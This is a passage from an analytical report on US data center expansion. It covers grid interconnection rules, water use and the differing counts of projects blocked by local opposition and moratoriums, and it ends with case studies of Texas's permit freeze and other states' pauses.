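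FERC has been more willing to speed up data centers that sit next to power plants. In December 2025 it ordered PJM to offer them new kinds of transmission service. According to Foley's *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, one of these lets a data center connect before the utility finishes its grid upgrades, if the data center accepts that the grid operator may interrupt its supply. This favors sites beside existing plants, especially training sites.

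In July 2026, PJM was preparing to file a "connect and manage" framework, under which data centers that didn't bring their own supply might lose power or have to switch to backup generators in an emergency, according to Utility Dive. Howland reports that FERC rejected this curtailment plan in October, along with an interim service for large customers and rules on bringing their own new capacity. Some of the proposals grid operators filed in November include similar ideas, with rules on flexible demand, customers bringing their own capacity and clearer costs.

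Utility Dive also reported that PJM plans a backstop auction to buy more supply, which could change who pays for capacity. The market monitor wants to go further and require new data centers either to bring their own generation or to buy it separately under 15-year contracts. That would protect households best, but each site would have to wait for its power plant.

### The companies' pledge

On March 4, 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI signed the Ratepayer Protection Pledge at the White House. *President Donald J. Trump Advances Energy Affordability with the Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (White House, 2026) summarizes the pledge as a promise to "build, bring, or buy" new power generation and to cover the full cost of the equipment that delivers it. According to MeriTalk, the companies also agreed to pay for power and infrastructure even if they don't use it. Ohio's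 minimum payment provides the same protection.

Power Magazine's *Hyperscalers Sign White House Pledge to Fund Data Center Power, Grid Upgrades* describes the White House pledge as non-regulatory, and the companies that signed it have to turn it into contracts with utilities and states. Many of the developers that build data centers and lease them to AI companies did not sign. A company can also pay for every wire to its site and still increase bills by raising the wholesale price of electricity, which caused two thirds of the increase in the Texas model.

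New generation is the part of the pledge that could lower wholesale prices. The July 2026 auction, held four months after the signing, drew less new capacity than the previous one. That is a weak test of the pledge, because a gas plant takes longer than four months to build, and plants that serve only a data center may never appear in the auction. The pledge's effects on construction could be visible within a few years.

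If companies do keep the promise, more of them will build gas plants at their own sites. On-site plants get some projects running sooner and make them less dependent on the local utility, but also expose them to air-permit disputes like the one xAI has faced near Memphis.

### Water on site and at the power plant

A data center uses water on site, mostly by evaporating it to carry heat away from the chips, and indirectly, through evaporation at the power plants that make its electricity. Those plants may be hundreds of miles away, on a different river, so a town that counts only on-site use measures its own burden correctly but misses the rest of the data center's water use.

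Companies report on-site water use in liters per kWh of electricity that the computing equipment draws. At 1 liter per kWh, a 1 GW site at full load draws 24 million kWh a day and uses about 24 million liters of water. The Environmental Protection Agency estimates that an American family uses 300 gallons a day at home, so the site uses as much water as about 21,000 families.

Actual averages are lower. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's 2024 report to Congress, by Arman Shehabi and colleagues, implies about 0.36 liters of water per kWh for US data centers in 2023. Microsoft reported 0.30 for its 2024 financial year, and Amazon reported 0.15 for 2024.

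| On-site water use | Liters per kWh | Daily use of a 1 GW site at full load |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy evaporative cooling, as in the example | 1.00 | 24 million liters |
| US average, 2023 | 0.36 | 8.6 million liters |
| Microsoft average, 2024 financial year | 0.30 | 7.2 million liters |
| Amazon average, 2024 | 0.15 | 3.6 million liters |

Company-wide averages of water use combine cool sites with hot ones and winter with summer. The peak day matters more to a water utility than the annual total, and evaporative cooling systems use most of their water on the hottest days, when residents are also watering their gardens.

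Closed-loop cooling needs very little water after the first fill, because fans or chillers push the heat into the outside air. Microsoft said in 2024 that its new closed-loop design would save more than 125 million liters of water a year at each data center.

Closed-loop cooling saves water on site but uses more electricity. If it adds 0.1 kWh for each kWh of computing, a 1 GW site needs another 100 MW, as much as several data centers drew before the AI boom. If that power comes from a gas plant with a cooling tower, which evaporates about 0.75 liters per kWh, the plant evaporates 0.075 liters for each liter saved on site. Closed-loop cooling therefore saves water overall.

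### How much water data centers use

Shehabi and colleagues estimated that US data centers used about 66 billion liters of water on site in 2023, and that the power plants supplying them used about 800 billion liters, or 12 times as much. The power plant figure is much less certain, because it depends on how much evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs researchers attribute to electricity generation.

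Both numbers are small for a country. The on-site total is about 48 million gallons a day. US public water systems withdrew about 39 billion gallons a day in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, so on-site use was around 0.1% of the public supply. It is growing quickly, though, and Shehabi and colleagues projected that the largest companies' data centers alone could use 60 to 124 billion liters a year on site by 2028.

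Data centers can use a large share of the water in small communities. In The Dalles, Oregon, a city of about 16,000 people, Google's data centers used 355 million gallons in 2021, more than a quarter of the city's water use. The city went to court to keep the figure from *The Oregonian* and released it only after a settlement. *The New York Times* reported in 2025 that a Meta data center accounted for about 10% of daily water use in Newton County, Georgia.

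Virginia's legislative auditor found that most data centers in the state used no more water than a large office building, while a few used far more. Residents have reason to ask about water, because a data center's effect on the local supply depends on its cooling design and the size of the town. They often can't get an answer, because companies tend to treat a site's water use as a trade secret, and company-wide averages don't show the effect on a particular well or reservoir.

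### Project Blue

Tucson, Arizona, turned down a large data center in 2025, mainly over water. The developer, Beale Infrastructure, wanted to build on 290 acres of desert outside the city. Officials knew the project as Project Blue, and local reporters linked it to Amazon. In June, Pima County's supervisors voted 3 to 2 to sell the land and rezone it. The developer also wanted the city to annex the site so that Tucson's water utility could serve it.

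The plan called for about 1,900 acre-feet of water a year, or 6.4 million liters a day. The developer promised to pay for a pipeline to bring treated wastewater to the site, and to return as much water to the system as it took out. But the site would have used drinking water until the pipeline was ready, and the city depends on the shrinking Colorado River. Large crowds objected at public meetings. On August 6, 2025, the city council voted unanimously to end its work on the annexation.

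Beale kept the site and switched to a closed-loop system with air cooling. The new system did not need a large supply of city water, so the project went ahead under the county's rezoning without annexation. In December 2025, Arizona's utility regulator approved a contract for Tucson Electric Power to supply the project. The council had kept the project from drawing heavily on city water, but it no longer had a say over the rest of the project, including the extra electricity that the new cooling system would use.

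## Counts of blocked projects and site-by-site checks

Project Blue shows why national counts of stopped data centers are hard to interpret. A researcher who recorded only the Tucson council's vote would have listed it as blocked.

The best-known US figures use different units, but their bigger disagreement is over which projects are real enough to count. According to Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the first three months of 2026. *The Datacenter Backlash Goes Bipartisan* (Barkin, Ma and Knuhtsen, 2026), published by the chip and data center research firm SemiAnalysis, repeats a September estimate that only about 1.5 GW of the roughly 20 GW in places with local restrictions would be late.

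### Adding up stopped projects

Data Center Watch, which belongs to the AI intelligence company 10a Labs, tracks political risks to data center projects. Its headline total adds up the announced value of blocked and delayed projects, so a $2 billion campus delayed by three months seems to count as much as one that its developer abandons.

The quarterly totals vary widely. Data Center Watch (2025) reported $98 billion for the second quarter of 2025, and The Online Citizen's *Data center opposition blocks US$130 billion in projects in record first quarter* (2026) puts the total for all of 2025 at $156 billion, so that quarter accounted for more than 60% of the year's total. In the second quarter of 2026 the total fell to 45 projects and $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). A few very large projects probably cause most of this variation,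 so a change from one quarter to the next is weak evidence that opposition has grown or weakened.

TechSpot also reports that the affected projects made up more than half of the large projects that Data Center Watch began tracking in that quarter. This share is not a failure rate for data centers in general, because a group that looks for local opposition will mostly find projects that face it.

Heatmap Pro counts only cancellations. Heatmap News' *Data Center Cancellations Top $260 Billion in 2026* (2026) reports that developers cancelled at least $260 billion of US projects in the first nine months of the year after sustained local opposition, about half of it in the third quarter. Heatmap's researchers survey public officials and read regulatory filings and local news. They think the total is too low because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. About half of the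 projects that met a local backlash in 2026 ended in cancellation.

Heatmap Pro counted 25 data center projects cancelled in 2025, with a combined electricity demand of at least 4.7 GW, according to Gizmodo's *Data Center Project Cancellations Quadrupled in 2025 as Locals Fight Back* (2026). That averages about 190 MW per project, well below the demand of a frontier site, though the average would be higher if the total omits projects that did not disclose their size.

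Relae, a climate consultancy formerly called Carbon Direct, found that community opposition stopped 16 data center projects in the third quarter of 2026, up from seven a year earlier (Johnson 2026, *Data center cancellations in Q3 doubled*). Local governments formally denied seven of the 16, zoning bans ended four, and developers withdrew the other five (McLaren 2026, *Data center cancellations double*).

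Relae valued the 16 projects at $64 billion, half of Heatmap's figure for the same three months. Both firms were counting US projects that opposition had ended, so the gap must come from which cancellations they found and how many they could put a value on. Relae's previous count, in Carbon Direct's *Why AI data centers are being blocked* (2026), listed 46 projects worth more than $170 billion from January 2024 to mid-May 2026, but it had values for only 35 of them. Its yearly figures of six in 2024, 25 in 2025 and more than 20 in 2026 add up to more than 50, not 46. Johnson gives Relae's total since 2024 as $271 million, which must mean billion. All of these dollar totals look uncertain by at least a factor of two.

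The cause is fairly clear when a county board votes no, as it is for most of Relae's 16. The cause of a withdrawal is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) describes a developer that dropped a 250 MW data center in North Carolina. The company blamed zoning ordinance changes that had delayed construction, but residents had also protested, petitioned and attended public meetings. Residents may have prompted those changes, in which case opposition stopped the project. But a company with a tenant and a power contract might have waited out the delay.

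These trackers all sell to people who worry about opposition. Data Center Watch charged $2,500 for its report on the second quarter of 2025 and sells its project-level data for 2026 at a price available on request. Heatmap Pro is a subscription service. Relae advises developers and investors on community risk before they choose a site. A large total helps all of them attract customers, and outsiders usually have to pay to check it project by project.

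### Checking sites one at a time

SemiAnalysis starts from construction sites instead of news about opposition. It sells a tracker of more than 5,000 facilities worldwide to infrastructure companies, energy companies and investors. According to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), staff read local filings, compare them with satellite images, and review every site dozens of times a year. They leave out projects they consider unlikely and estimate dates for the rest from how long similar buildings have taken.

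One example is Data City, a 5 GW campus announced by Energy Abundance, with 300 MW due in 2026. Knuhtsen and colleagues found no news since the announcement and no physical progress in satellite images. SemiAnalysis never expected this capacity, though anyone who relied on the announcement would now count 300 MW as delayed. Similarly, some public estimates put Cloudburst's campus in San Marcos, Texas, at 1.2 GW by the end of 2026, but the company had planned only 50 MW for that year.

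This filter largely determines what SemiAnalysis concludes about opposition. Knuhtsen and colleagues think opponents often stop speculative rezonings but only rarely slow funded projects that are already under way. They class nearly all the well-known withdrawals as speculative, including the developer Compass's withdrawal in Prince William County, Virginia. Those projects had no equipment on order, no interconnection agreement and nothing due to open in 2026.

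In October SemiAnalysis updated its estimate of delayed projects to three, totaling about 2.3 GW out of 21 GW in places with moratoriums, according to Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*. That figure excludes the statewide freeze on environmental permits in Texas. The other moratoriums mostly don't delay projects, because a county may pause data centers when nobody is building one there, after the only project has its approvals, or for a period that ends before the project needs anything from the county.

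The gap between SemiAnalysis's and Data Center Watch's figures isn't explained by one using gigawatts and the other dollars. Meta's Hyperion campus costs about $10 billion per GW, and a proposed campus in Troup County, Georgia, about $16 billion ($9.7 billion for nearly 600 MW). At those prices, Data Center Watch's $130 billion comes to roughly 8 to 13 GW in one quarter. The figure would be lower if many of the announced values include chips, but it would probably still be more than SemiAnalysis expects all the local moratoriums to delay.

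The rest of the gap comes from what each firm calls a project. The table compares the four trackers.

| Tracker | What it counts | Latest US figure | How it makes money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Center Watch | Projects that opposition blocked or delayed, at announced value | 45 projects, $68 billion, second quarter of 2026 | Sells reports and project data |
| Heatmap Pro | Projects cancelled after sustained opposition, at disclosed value | $130 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Sells subscriptions |
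| Relae | Projects that opposition stopped | 16 projects, $64 billion, third quarter of 2026 | Advises developers and investors |
| SemiAnalysis | Capacity it believes in that a local moratorium will make late | 3 projects, 2.3 GW of 21 GW, October 2026 | Sells forecasts to investors, energy and infrastructure companies |

SemiAnalysis's number is low partly because its model excludes projects whose developers have not yet ordered equipment. If residents defeat a rezoning before that point, the model does not count the loss. That is reasonable for capacity due in 2026 or 2027, because a campus with no equipment on order was not going to open by then. It is less reasonable for 2029, because most real projects also begin as a rezoning with no equipment on order, and some of the defeated ones would have found tenants.

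SemiAnalysis has commercial interests too. Its customers pay for a forecast they can use to invest, which gives it a good reason to be accurate, and Knuhtsen and colleagues spend a good part of their article mocking competitors' data. As evidence of accuracy, they report that their forecast of the capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of 2026 moved by only about 1% over six months. However, a stable forecast can still be wrong, and the site-by-site list is available only to paying customers.

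### City and county moratoriums

Counts of moratoriums differ even more than counts of projects. The figure of 127 that Korolov cited matches a tracker from Interconnected Capital, which had listed 116 restrictions two weeks earlier, according to Engineering Inc.'s *Pausing Progress?*. *Local backlash led to more than 300 US data center bans* (Chang, 2026) reports more than 300 local bans and moratoriums from 2023 to the end of June 2026, most of them enacted in 2026. *Data Center Moratorium 2026 Tracker* (Adhikari, 2026) uses the agendas and minutes of local government meetings and counts 632 jurisdictions by September. That total includes staff studies and ordinances that councils have introduced but not passed.

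The legal researcher Michael Bommarito has published the most open count. For *Moratorium Nation* (2026), he used AI research agents to collect about 4,400 ordinances, resolutions, board minutes and news articles. He found 222 moratoriums in 30 states as of April 2026, about 207 of which covered data centers. The others covered only things like batteries, solar farms or cryptocurrency mining. The paper's free dataset, which has the same name, lists 148 of the 222 as in force, 24 as pending, and 50 as replaced, expired or rescinded. Using 222 as the number of places currently closed to data centers therefore overstates it by half.

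Local moratoriums have clearly become more common. Of those with a known date, local governments adopted 59 in 2025 and 130 in the first four months of 2026. A later count in Bommarito's survey, posted on the research repository SSRN, lists 173 passed in June 2026 alone, compared with 8 in June 2025. Ohio had the most in April, with 35, followed by Michigan with 34 and Georgia with 24. By August, Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026) was citing a Georgia Tech count of almost 40 in Georgia.

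Most of these measures are pauses while officials write development standards, and few are outright bans, as Aton (2026) reports in *Coming to a county near you*. Montgomery County, Maryland, approved an 18-month moratorium on permits for data centers of 25 MW or more, according to S&P Global (2026). Among the 154 texts for which Bommarito could establish a duration, the median was 365 days and the range was 90 days to ten years. Some moratoria end early, as in Mason, Michigan, which lifted a 90-day moratorium in under five weeks after adopting a new zoning district.

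The places that stop projects often aren't the ones that pass moratoriums. Virginia has more stopped projects than any other state in Carbon Direct's list, 11 of the 46, but it is one of two states, with Pennsylvania, where Bommarito found that the law doesn't allow local moratoriums at all. Loudoun County, the largest data center market in the world, concluded that it couldn't pause applications and instead made every new data center apply for a special exception. Virginia's local governments refuse projects individually, so their refusals would not appear on a map of moratoriums or in a check like SemiAnalysis's, which looks at capacity inside moratorium areas.

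### How much time a pause costs

A moratorium delays a project only if the project needs the frozen approval before the moratorium ends. If a pause lasts *P* months and a project has *S* months of slack when the pause begins, then

delay = *P* − *S*, or zero if *S* is longer than *P*.

Suppose a county pauses all data center approvals for 12 months, which is about the median length, and three sites lie inside it.

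| Site | Size | Approval it still needs | Slack | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 GW | None, permits in hand | No limit | 0 months |
| B | 1 GW | Zoning, in month 4 | 4 months | 12 − 4 = 8 months |
| C | 0.6 GW | A permit, in month 14 | 14 months | 0 months |

The moratorium covers 2.1 GW but delays only 1 GW of it, by 8 months. A headline about capacity "under moratorium" would give the 2.1 GW figure. A tracker that counts delayed projects at full value would record site B at $10 to $16 billion, the same as if the developer had abandoned it. The actual loss is 8 months' use of a 1 GW site that should then run for many years.

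In this example, almost half of the covered capacity is late. SemiAnalysis estimated that share for real projects at about 8% in September and 11% in October, so most of the capacity it tracks must resemble sites A and C. Barkin and colleagues give the same explanation, that most of the exposed capacity already had protections or didn't need the affected approval until after the pause ended.

Lost computing grows faster than the length of a pause. If the county adds six months to the pause, making it 50% longer, site B is 14 months late and site C, which had lost no time, is 4 months late. Delayed capacity rises from 1 GW to 1.6 GW. Multiplying each site's size by its delay gives 16.4 GW-months of lost computing, about twice the 8 GW-months lost without the extension. Story County and Clayton County in Iowa have both extended their moratoriums, so an estimate that assumes every pause ends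 on its original date will be too low.

A delay can push back a site's opening by less than its full length if the site would have had to wait for power anyway. For example, if a site's grid connection is due 6 months after its buildings would have been finished, an 8-month zoning delay makes the site open only 2 months late. Gaps like this are common at the largest sites, including Meta's Hyperion and Prometheus, where finished buildings sit idle.

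The formula also assumes that a project resumes where it left off, but an agency may reopen to a backlog of applications, and the rules may have changed. WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* notes that a pause often lapses once permanent rules exist, and that those rules may matter more than the pause did. If site B's new zoning code requires it to sit a quarter of a mile from any house and its parcel is too small, the 8-month delay no longer applies, and the project must either get more land or be abandoned.

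Site A's zero is not quite certain. Bommarito found that 77% of the moratorium texts he analyzed contain no exemptions, even for projects that already have permits. Developers with permits can often argue that they have vested rights, meaning a government can't take back a permission they have already relied on, and a county that ignores those rights risks having to pay compensation. A 2025 Indiana law bars local governments from applying a moratorium to pending applications. A developer who has to go to court to enforce these protections may still lose some months.

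Moratoriums can be weak in court for other reasons. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* explains that a lawful one needs a nondiscriminatory scope and a valid public purpose, such as protecting health or addressing an infrastructure shortage. Only about one in five of the texts Bommarito read includes the detailed findings judges expect. Few developers would need to sue over a 12-month pause, though, because the case could easily last longer than the pause.

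### Opposition and the other causes of delay

Counts of data centers delayed for any reason are much larger, and people sometimes cite them as if residents had caused the delays. In February 2026, Sightline Climate examined 140 projects, with 16 GW of demand, that developers planned to finish that year (Hiar 2026, *Data center construction delays grow*). Wang (2026) wrote in Sightline's *Data center outlook* that 30% to 50% of the 2026 pipeline was unlikely to come online by the end of the year, with opposition only one of several causes. In June, the analytics firm Currence estimated that perhaps half of projects were late, and Denning (2026), in *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance*, attributes the delays to both access to electricity and local resistance.

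Knuhtsen and colleagues criticize the denominator of Sightline's percentage. By April, Sightline counted roughly 12 GW of US capacity due in 2026, with only about 5 GW under construction. SemiAnalysis says the two largest cloud companies alone had more than 5 GW under construction, not counting what other developers were building for them. If Sightline tracks mainly large public announcements, its list will be full of the projects most likely to be delayed. The criticism seems right about the construction figure. But it is still reasonable to ask how much of the capacity companies announce for a given year will open in that year, which Sightline's percentage estimates.

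Firms that check individual sites also disagree. Business Report's *The US data center boom isn't dying* (2026) covers work by SynMax, a satellite analytics firm, and IIR Energy, which tracks industrial projects. Of the 37 GW that IIR expected to open in the United States in 2027, about 20 GW had not begun land clearing by August 4. The median project takes about 18 months from the start of land clearing, so SynMax expects far less to open that year than SemiAnalysis does. Barkin and colleagues counted about three quarters of the 33.8 GW due in their top 20 states as under construction by November 1. Builders may have started many sites in those three months, but it is more likely that the two firms track different projects and define the start of construction differently.

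Electricity is the main obstacle in SynMax and IIR's figures. Roughly 600 GW of proposed US projects are still looking for power, while 183 GW have signed construction or supply agreements with utilities. SemiAnalysis counts 21 GW in areas with moratoriums, far less than the 600 GW, though most of that 600 GW will probably never be built. Korolov also reported in August that power and other constraints were delaying more projects than moratoriums were.

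Equipment can take longer to arrive than a typical moratorium lasts. Generation step-up transformers, which connect a power plant to the grid, now have average lead times of more than three years. A developer who has already ordered them can wait out a one-year moratorium with no delay, but one who won't put down a deposit until the zoning is settled finishes a year later. This favors the companies that build frontier sites, which have the money to order early.

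Labor is the hardest cause to measure, and none of these trackers gives a figure for it. Business Report mentions workers only in a list, with equipment and financing, of what a project has usually secured by the time it breaks ground.

Ordinary construction problems account for some of the best-documented delays. In New Jersey, the developer DataOne promised the cloud company Nebius a first 50 MW in four months. Late deliveries from suppliers added two months, and installing the mechanical and electrical equipment took much longer than putting up the building. The full 50 MW took 10 or 11 months, which is still fast by industry standards. Core Scientific ran into permit problems, a redesign to suit Nvidia's new chips, and bad weather at its site in Denton, Texas. Knuhtsen and colleagues don't mention opposition from neighbors in either case.

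A campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how hard it is to isolate the effect of opposition when it is one cause among several. STACK Infrastructure and Oracle are developing the campus for the Stargate program, and in June 2026 Oracle was still telling investors that customers would get capacity in the first half of 2027. The site was to run on two separate gas plants. For each plant, the developer requested a limit just under 250 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, the threshold for a stricter federal permit. State regulators found that the plants could emit up to 521 and 388 tons. In March they postponed their decision by three months and ordered a public hearing, citing about 7,155 public comments and the developer's plan to amend its applications.

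In April Oracle dropped the turbines and applied to use fuel cells, which emit far less. But fuel cells also need gas, and the only planned supply was a new pipeline, which the State Land Office had already refused to let cross state land. FERC's staff then protested that the pipeline lacked a sign-off from the state's historic preservation office, and several environmental groups intervened. In May FERC opened a full review. SemiAnalysis moved its date for first power to 2029.

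Knuhtsen and colleagues classify this case under permitting and local opposition, and argue that opponents rarely stop a project of this size but can delay it enough that it misses its deadlines. The public comments clearly contributed to the three-month postponement. But most of the two-year delay came from the lack of an approved pipeline route, which the developer would have needed even if every resident had supported the project. Data Center Watch could reasonably list the whole campus as delayed by opposition, though an engineer would probably attribute the delay to the pipeline.

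Relae's own findings suggest that some of the delay that trackers attribute to residents began with the developer. In the seven cases that Carbon Direct studied in depth, secrecy and poor process were the most consistent source of opposition, ahead of water or electricity. The outcome was largely settled by the first public hearing, and benefits offered late did not change it. Because all seven cases went badly, they can't show how often an open process would have worked.

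### Projects that nobody proposes

Trackers record cancellations only of announced projects, and SemiAnalysis includes only credible ones. Both therefore omit data centers that companies decided not to propose because they expected to lose to local opposition.

Companies can now expect local opposition in more places. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists local governments that restricted data centers before anyone had applied to build one. Santa Fe County, New Mexico, adopted an 18-month moratorium in June. Harpersville, Alabama, adopted a six-month moratorium after developers approached neighboring communities. Independence County, Arkansas, barred data centers through 2031 because of its limited water supply. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a $2 billion data center across the state line in Hermantown, Minnesota.

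SemiAnalysis's method counts no loss from any of these, because there was no project to delay. Given the formula, that is correct for the next year or two, but the longer-run loss depends on where the company builds instead. The United States has more than 3,000 counties, and a few hundred local moratoriums leave most of them open. If a developer's second choice is nearly as good as its first, it loses a few months of searching and perhaps needs a longer power line. But moratoriums cluster in places like Ohio, Michigan and Georgia, where developers have been most active, presumably because power and land there suit them. A few hundred moratoriums could therefore close off a much larger share of the good sites than of the country's land.

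Both methods also miss the added cost of projects that go ahead. Aton notes that a patchwork of local rules adds time and expense, and that companies must now lobby hundreds of local governments. If a developer pays for a grid upgrade, changes the cooling or buys a wider buffer of land to win a vote, the project won't appear on any list of blocked projects, and SemiAnalysis's model will show the site opening on schedule.

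Trackers can also overcount cancellations by including moved projects and duplicate filings. None of the published dollar totals subtracts the projects that reappeared elsewhere. Subtracting them would require following each cancelled project's tenant to its next site, but developers often hide the tenant's name.

Measuring the missing proposals would take a different kind of study, such as one comparing new applications for grid connections in counties with a moratorium and in their neighbors, before and after the vote. Stokes made a similar comparison of Ontario precincts with and without turbines. If applications fell in the paused counties and rose next door, the moratoriums would mostly be moving data centers to neighboring counties. If applications fell in both, that would suggest developers had given up on the area. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

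## Case studies of state-wide pauses and refused projects

Developers can often avoid a county moratorium by moving a few miles to the next county, but a statewide pause closes every county at once. Texas is the largest test so far. It has more operating data centers than any state except Virginia, and about a quarter of the AI construction planned in the United States, according to CNN figures cited in *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026).

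### The Texas freeze

In November 2025 Governor Greg Abbott, a Republican, said he wanted Texas to become an "epicenter of AI development." By June 2026 he was ordering the state's electricity regulator, the Public Utility Commission, and its grid operator, ERCOT, to make data centers pay the full cost of the equipment that serves them. *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers* (Cobler, 2026) links the reversal to public anger across the state ahead of Abbott's November reelection bid. In July the commission's chair responded by asking the legislature for more authority over the industry.

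On August 3 Texas Governor Abbott ordered an audit of every data center that wanted a grid connection and stopped connection approvals until it was done (Cobler, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*, 2026). ERCOT had already planned an audit, but the order changed its timetable and added questions (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data centers*, 2026). By November ERCOT was auditing 465 projects and aimed to finish in December. Officials warned that the pause could affect their long-term forecast of electricity demand (Walton, *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor's data center audit by December*, 2026).

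Meanwhile, the Public Utility Commission was loosening its own connection rules. It dropped a non-refundable fee it had proposed in March and gave developers longer to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). In Ohio, a study fee and minimum payments cut the connection queue by about two thirds. Texas stopped both serious and speculative developers for a few months, but gave up a fee that would have kept discouraging speculative developers afterward.

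On September 21 Abbott extended the pause to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ), which issues air permits for gas plants and diesel generators, and stormwater permits for construction sites. He told the agency not to issue any permits to data centers until ERCOT and the state water board had completed their audits.

Four weeks later two watchdog groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, published a list of 35 permitting actions that TCEQ had taken for data centers since the order. In 14 cases the agency had assigned an engineer or fast-tracked the application. It had granted stormwater coverage in 11, signed off on emissions estimates in seven, and notified the public in three (Baddour 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). Abbott's press secretary replied that the pause applied to approving permits, not processing them, and that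 the agency had approved none.

That reply is inconsistent with the 11 stormwater approvals, which a builder needs before clearing land on a large site. Most of the other actions only moved applications forward, so the total of 35 overstates how far the agency departed from the order. But those steps helped developers by shortening their wait once approvals resumed. TCEQ said it had suspended the stormwater permits that Public Citizen identified (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). It then shut down its automated filing system and made applicants submit paper forms for staff to review, which suggests that the software had been granting permit coverage without anyone checking what the site was for.

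Abbott lost the election on November 3 to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who had promised a longer pause. On November 13 Abbott's office told TCEQ that ERCOT had finished gathering information on how data centers affect communities, and TCEQ resumed approving environmental permits after an eight-week freeze. Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026) dates the restart to Monday, November 16, and criticizes the failure to tell the public.

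Abbott wrote in his September letter that TCEQ needed the audit results to judge applications, but the agency resumed environmental permitting before ERCOT had reported them. *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* (2026), a *Texas Tribune* story carried by The Gilmer Mirror, says that ERCOT has answers from 93% of the 465 projects, will report its findings on December 10, and will discuss them with the utility commission on December 17. Those dates matter most to developers waiting for grid connections, because Abbott tied the August pause on connections to the audit. Barkin and colleagues point out that filing the report does not by itself reopen approvals.

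### Why the freeze stopped sites with their own power

Texas developers who lost access to the grid under the August order could still build an off-grid gas plant to serve a single campus. Such a plant needs no approval from ERCOT, but it does need an air permit from TCEQ, so the September order closed that route. The September order also applied to sites with grid power, since nearly all of them keep diesel generators for backup, which need air permits too.

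Thomas (2026) reports in *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*, a newsletter from the data firm Cleanview, that for almost two months the firm's daily checks of the state's air permit database found no new permits for gas plants meant for data centers. Within days of the restart, TCEQ had approved 2.9 GW. Another 38 applications were pending, and Thomas expects the agency to approve 6 to 10 GW of them before Abbott leaves office on January 19.

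Air permits were not scarce overall, though. Developers now hold permits for 24 GW of on-site gas generation in Texas, more than a quarter of the capacity of all gas plants operating in the state, and only about 3 GW of it is running or under construction. The rest is waiting for a developer or a customer to go ahead. But a permit for one site can't be used at another, so the freeze mainly hurt companies that were already building more data halls than their permits could power. The US Environmental Protection Agency said in September 2025 that developers waiting for an air permit could legally begin the parts of a project that emit nothing, which make up much of a campus.

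Thomas describes three campuses in this position.

| Campus | User | On-site power with a permit | What the developer still needed in mid-November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near Brownsville | SpaceX | 35 mobile turbines, about 750 MW, which eight permanent turbines would eventually replace | Nothing for this plant, whose permit came that week |
| Shackelford County | OpenAI | 210 engines, 709 MW | A replacement permit for 620 engines, 2.6 GW |
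| Nexus Hubbard, south of Dallas | Anthropic | 24 engines, about 490 MW | A second permit for turbines of up to 5.2 GW |

SpaceX began installing its mobile turbines before it had the permit, according to Cleanview's satellite analysis. In Shackelford County, the developer Vantage is constructing all ten buildings at once, though it has permitted power for less than half the campus. Before the freeze, TCEQ estimated that it would issue the larger permit on December 15. If it does so by January 19, the freeze will have delayed that application by at most five weeks, and the buildings may not need the extra engines by then.

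Anthropic's site is more exposed to a permit freeze. The developer, Nexus, told regulators that the plant will have no physical link to any utility, so the engines must supply all the power. Anthropic has signed four leases there, and *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Google guaranteed Anthropic's rent and power payments, which helped Nexus get a $15 billion loan led by Morgan Stanley. The existing permit covers less than a third of the 1.6 GW planned, and Thomas sees no way for the second permit to arrive in time. If the next governor freezes permits again, the campus could open at a fraction of its planned size and stay that size until the freeze ends.

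### The next governor of Texas

Hinojosa has called for an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature passes protections for residents. She wants companies to hire union labor and stop using non-disclosure agreements. Barkin and colleagues also call for protecting household bills and ending tax incentives. The legislature's regular session runs from January 12 to May 31, 2027. A pause starting on her first day in office would last a little over four months if it ended with the session, or about seven if it ended when new laws took effect in late summer.

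*Under Hinojosa, Texas data center approvals could stay paused* (Foxhall, 2026) describes a pause that would hold until the legislature meets to write protections. The pause could last much longer, because the legislature holds a regular session only every other year. If it fails to pass a law by May 31, Hinojosa would have to call a special session, lift the pause without the protections, or leave it in place into 2029. According to *Texas Democrats promised to rein in data centers* (Walden, 2026), Democrats won a majority of the state's leadership positions and now have to decide what the rules should say.

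It is also less certain that she could impose a pause the way Abbott did. Abbott acted by letter, and the agencies that obeyed were led by commissioners he had appointed. Texas commissioners serve staggered six-year terms, and a governor can't simply fire a predecessor's appointees. Developers could also sue an agency that refused to decide applications that meet the legal requirements.

Hinojosa's promise of a moratorium has already worked against its purpose, because announcing it months in advance gave developers a deadline. They have eleven weeks between the election and the inauguration to get permits from a friendlier administration, and TCEQ is issuing them.

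The election is hard to read as a vote on data centers, although Hinojosa campaigned heavily on them, because Abbott had already imposed a pause of his own and voters were choosing between a short pause and a long one. Data Center Watch wrote in September that there was limited evidence that a candidate's position on data centers consistently decides elections.

### New York, Oregon and Loudoun County

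New York was the first state to adopt a statewide moratorium. In July 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul ordered a one-year pause on new hyperscale data centers while officials write standards. None of the leading sites in Epoch AI's ranking is in New York, so the order probably delays little frontier computing now and mainly removes the state from developers' lists of possible sites.

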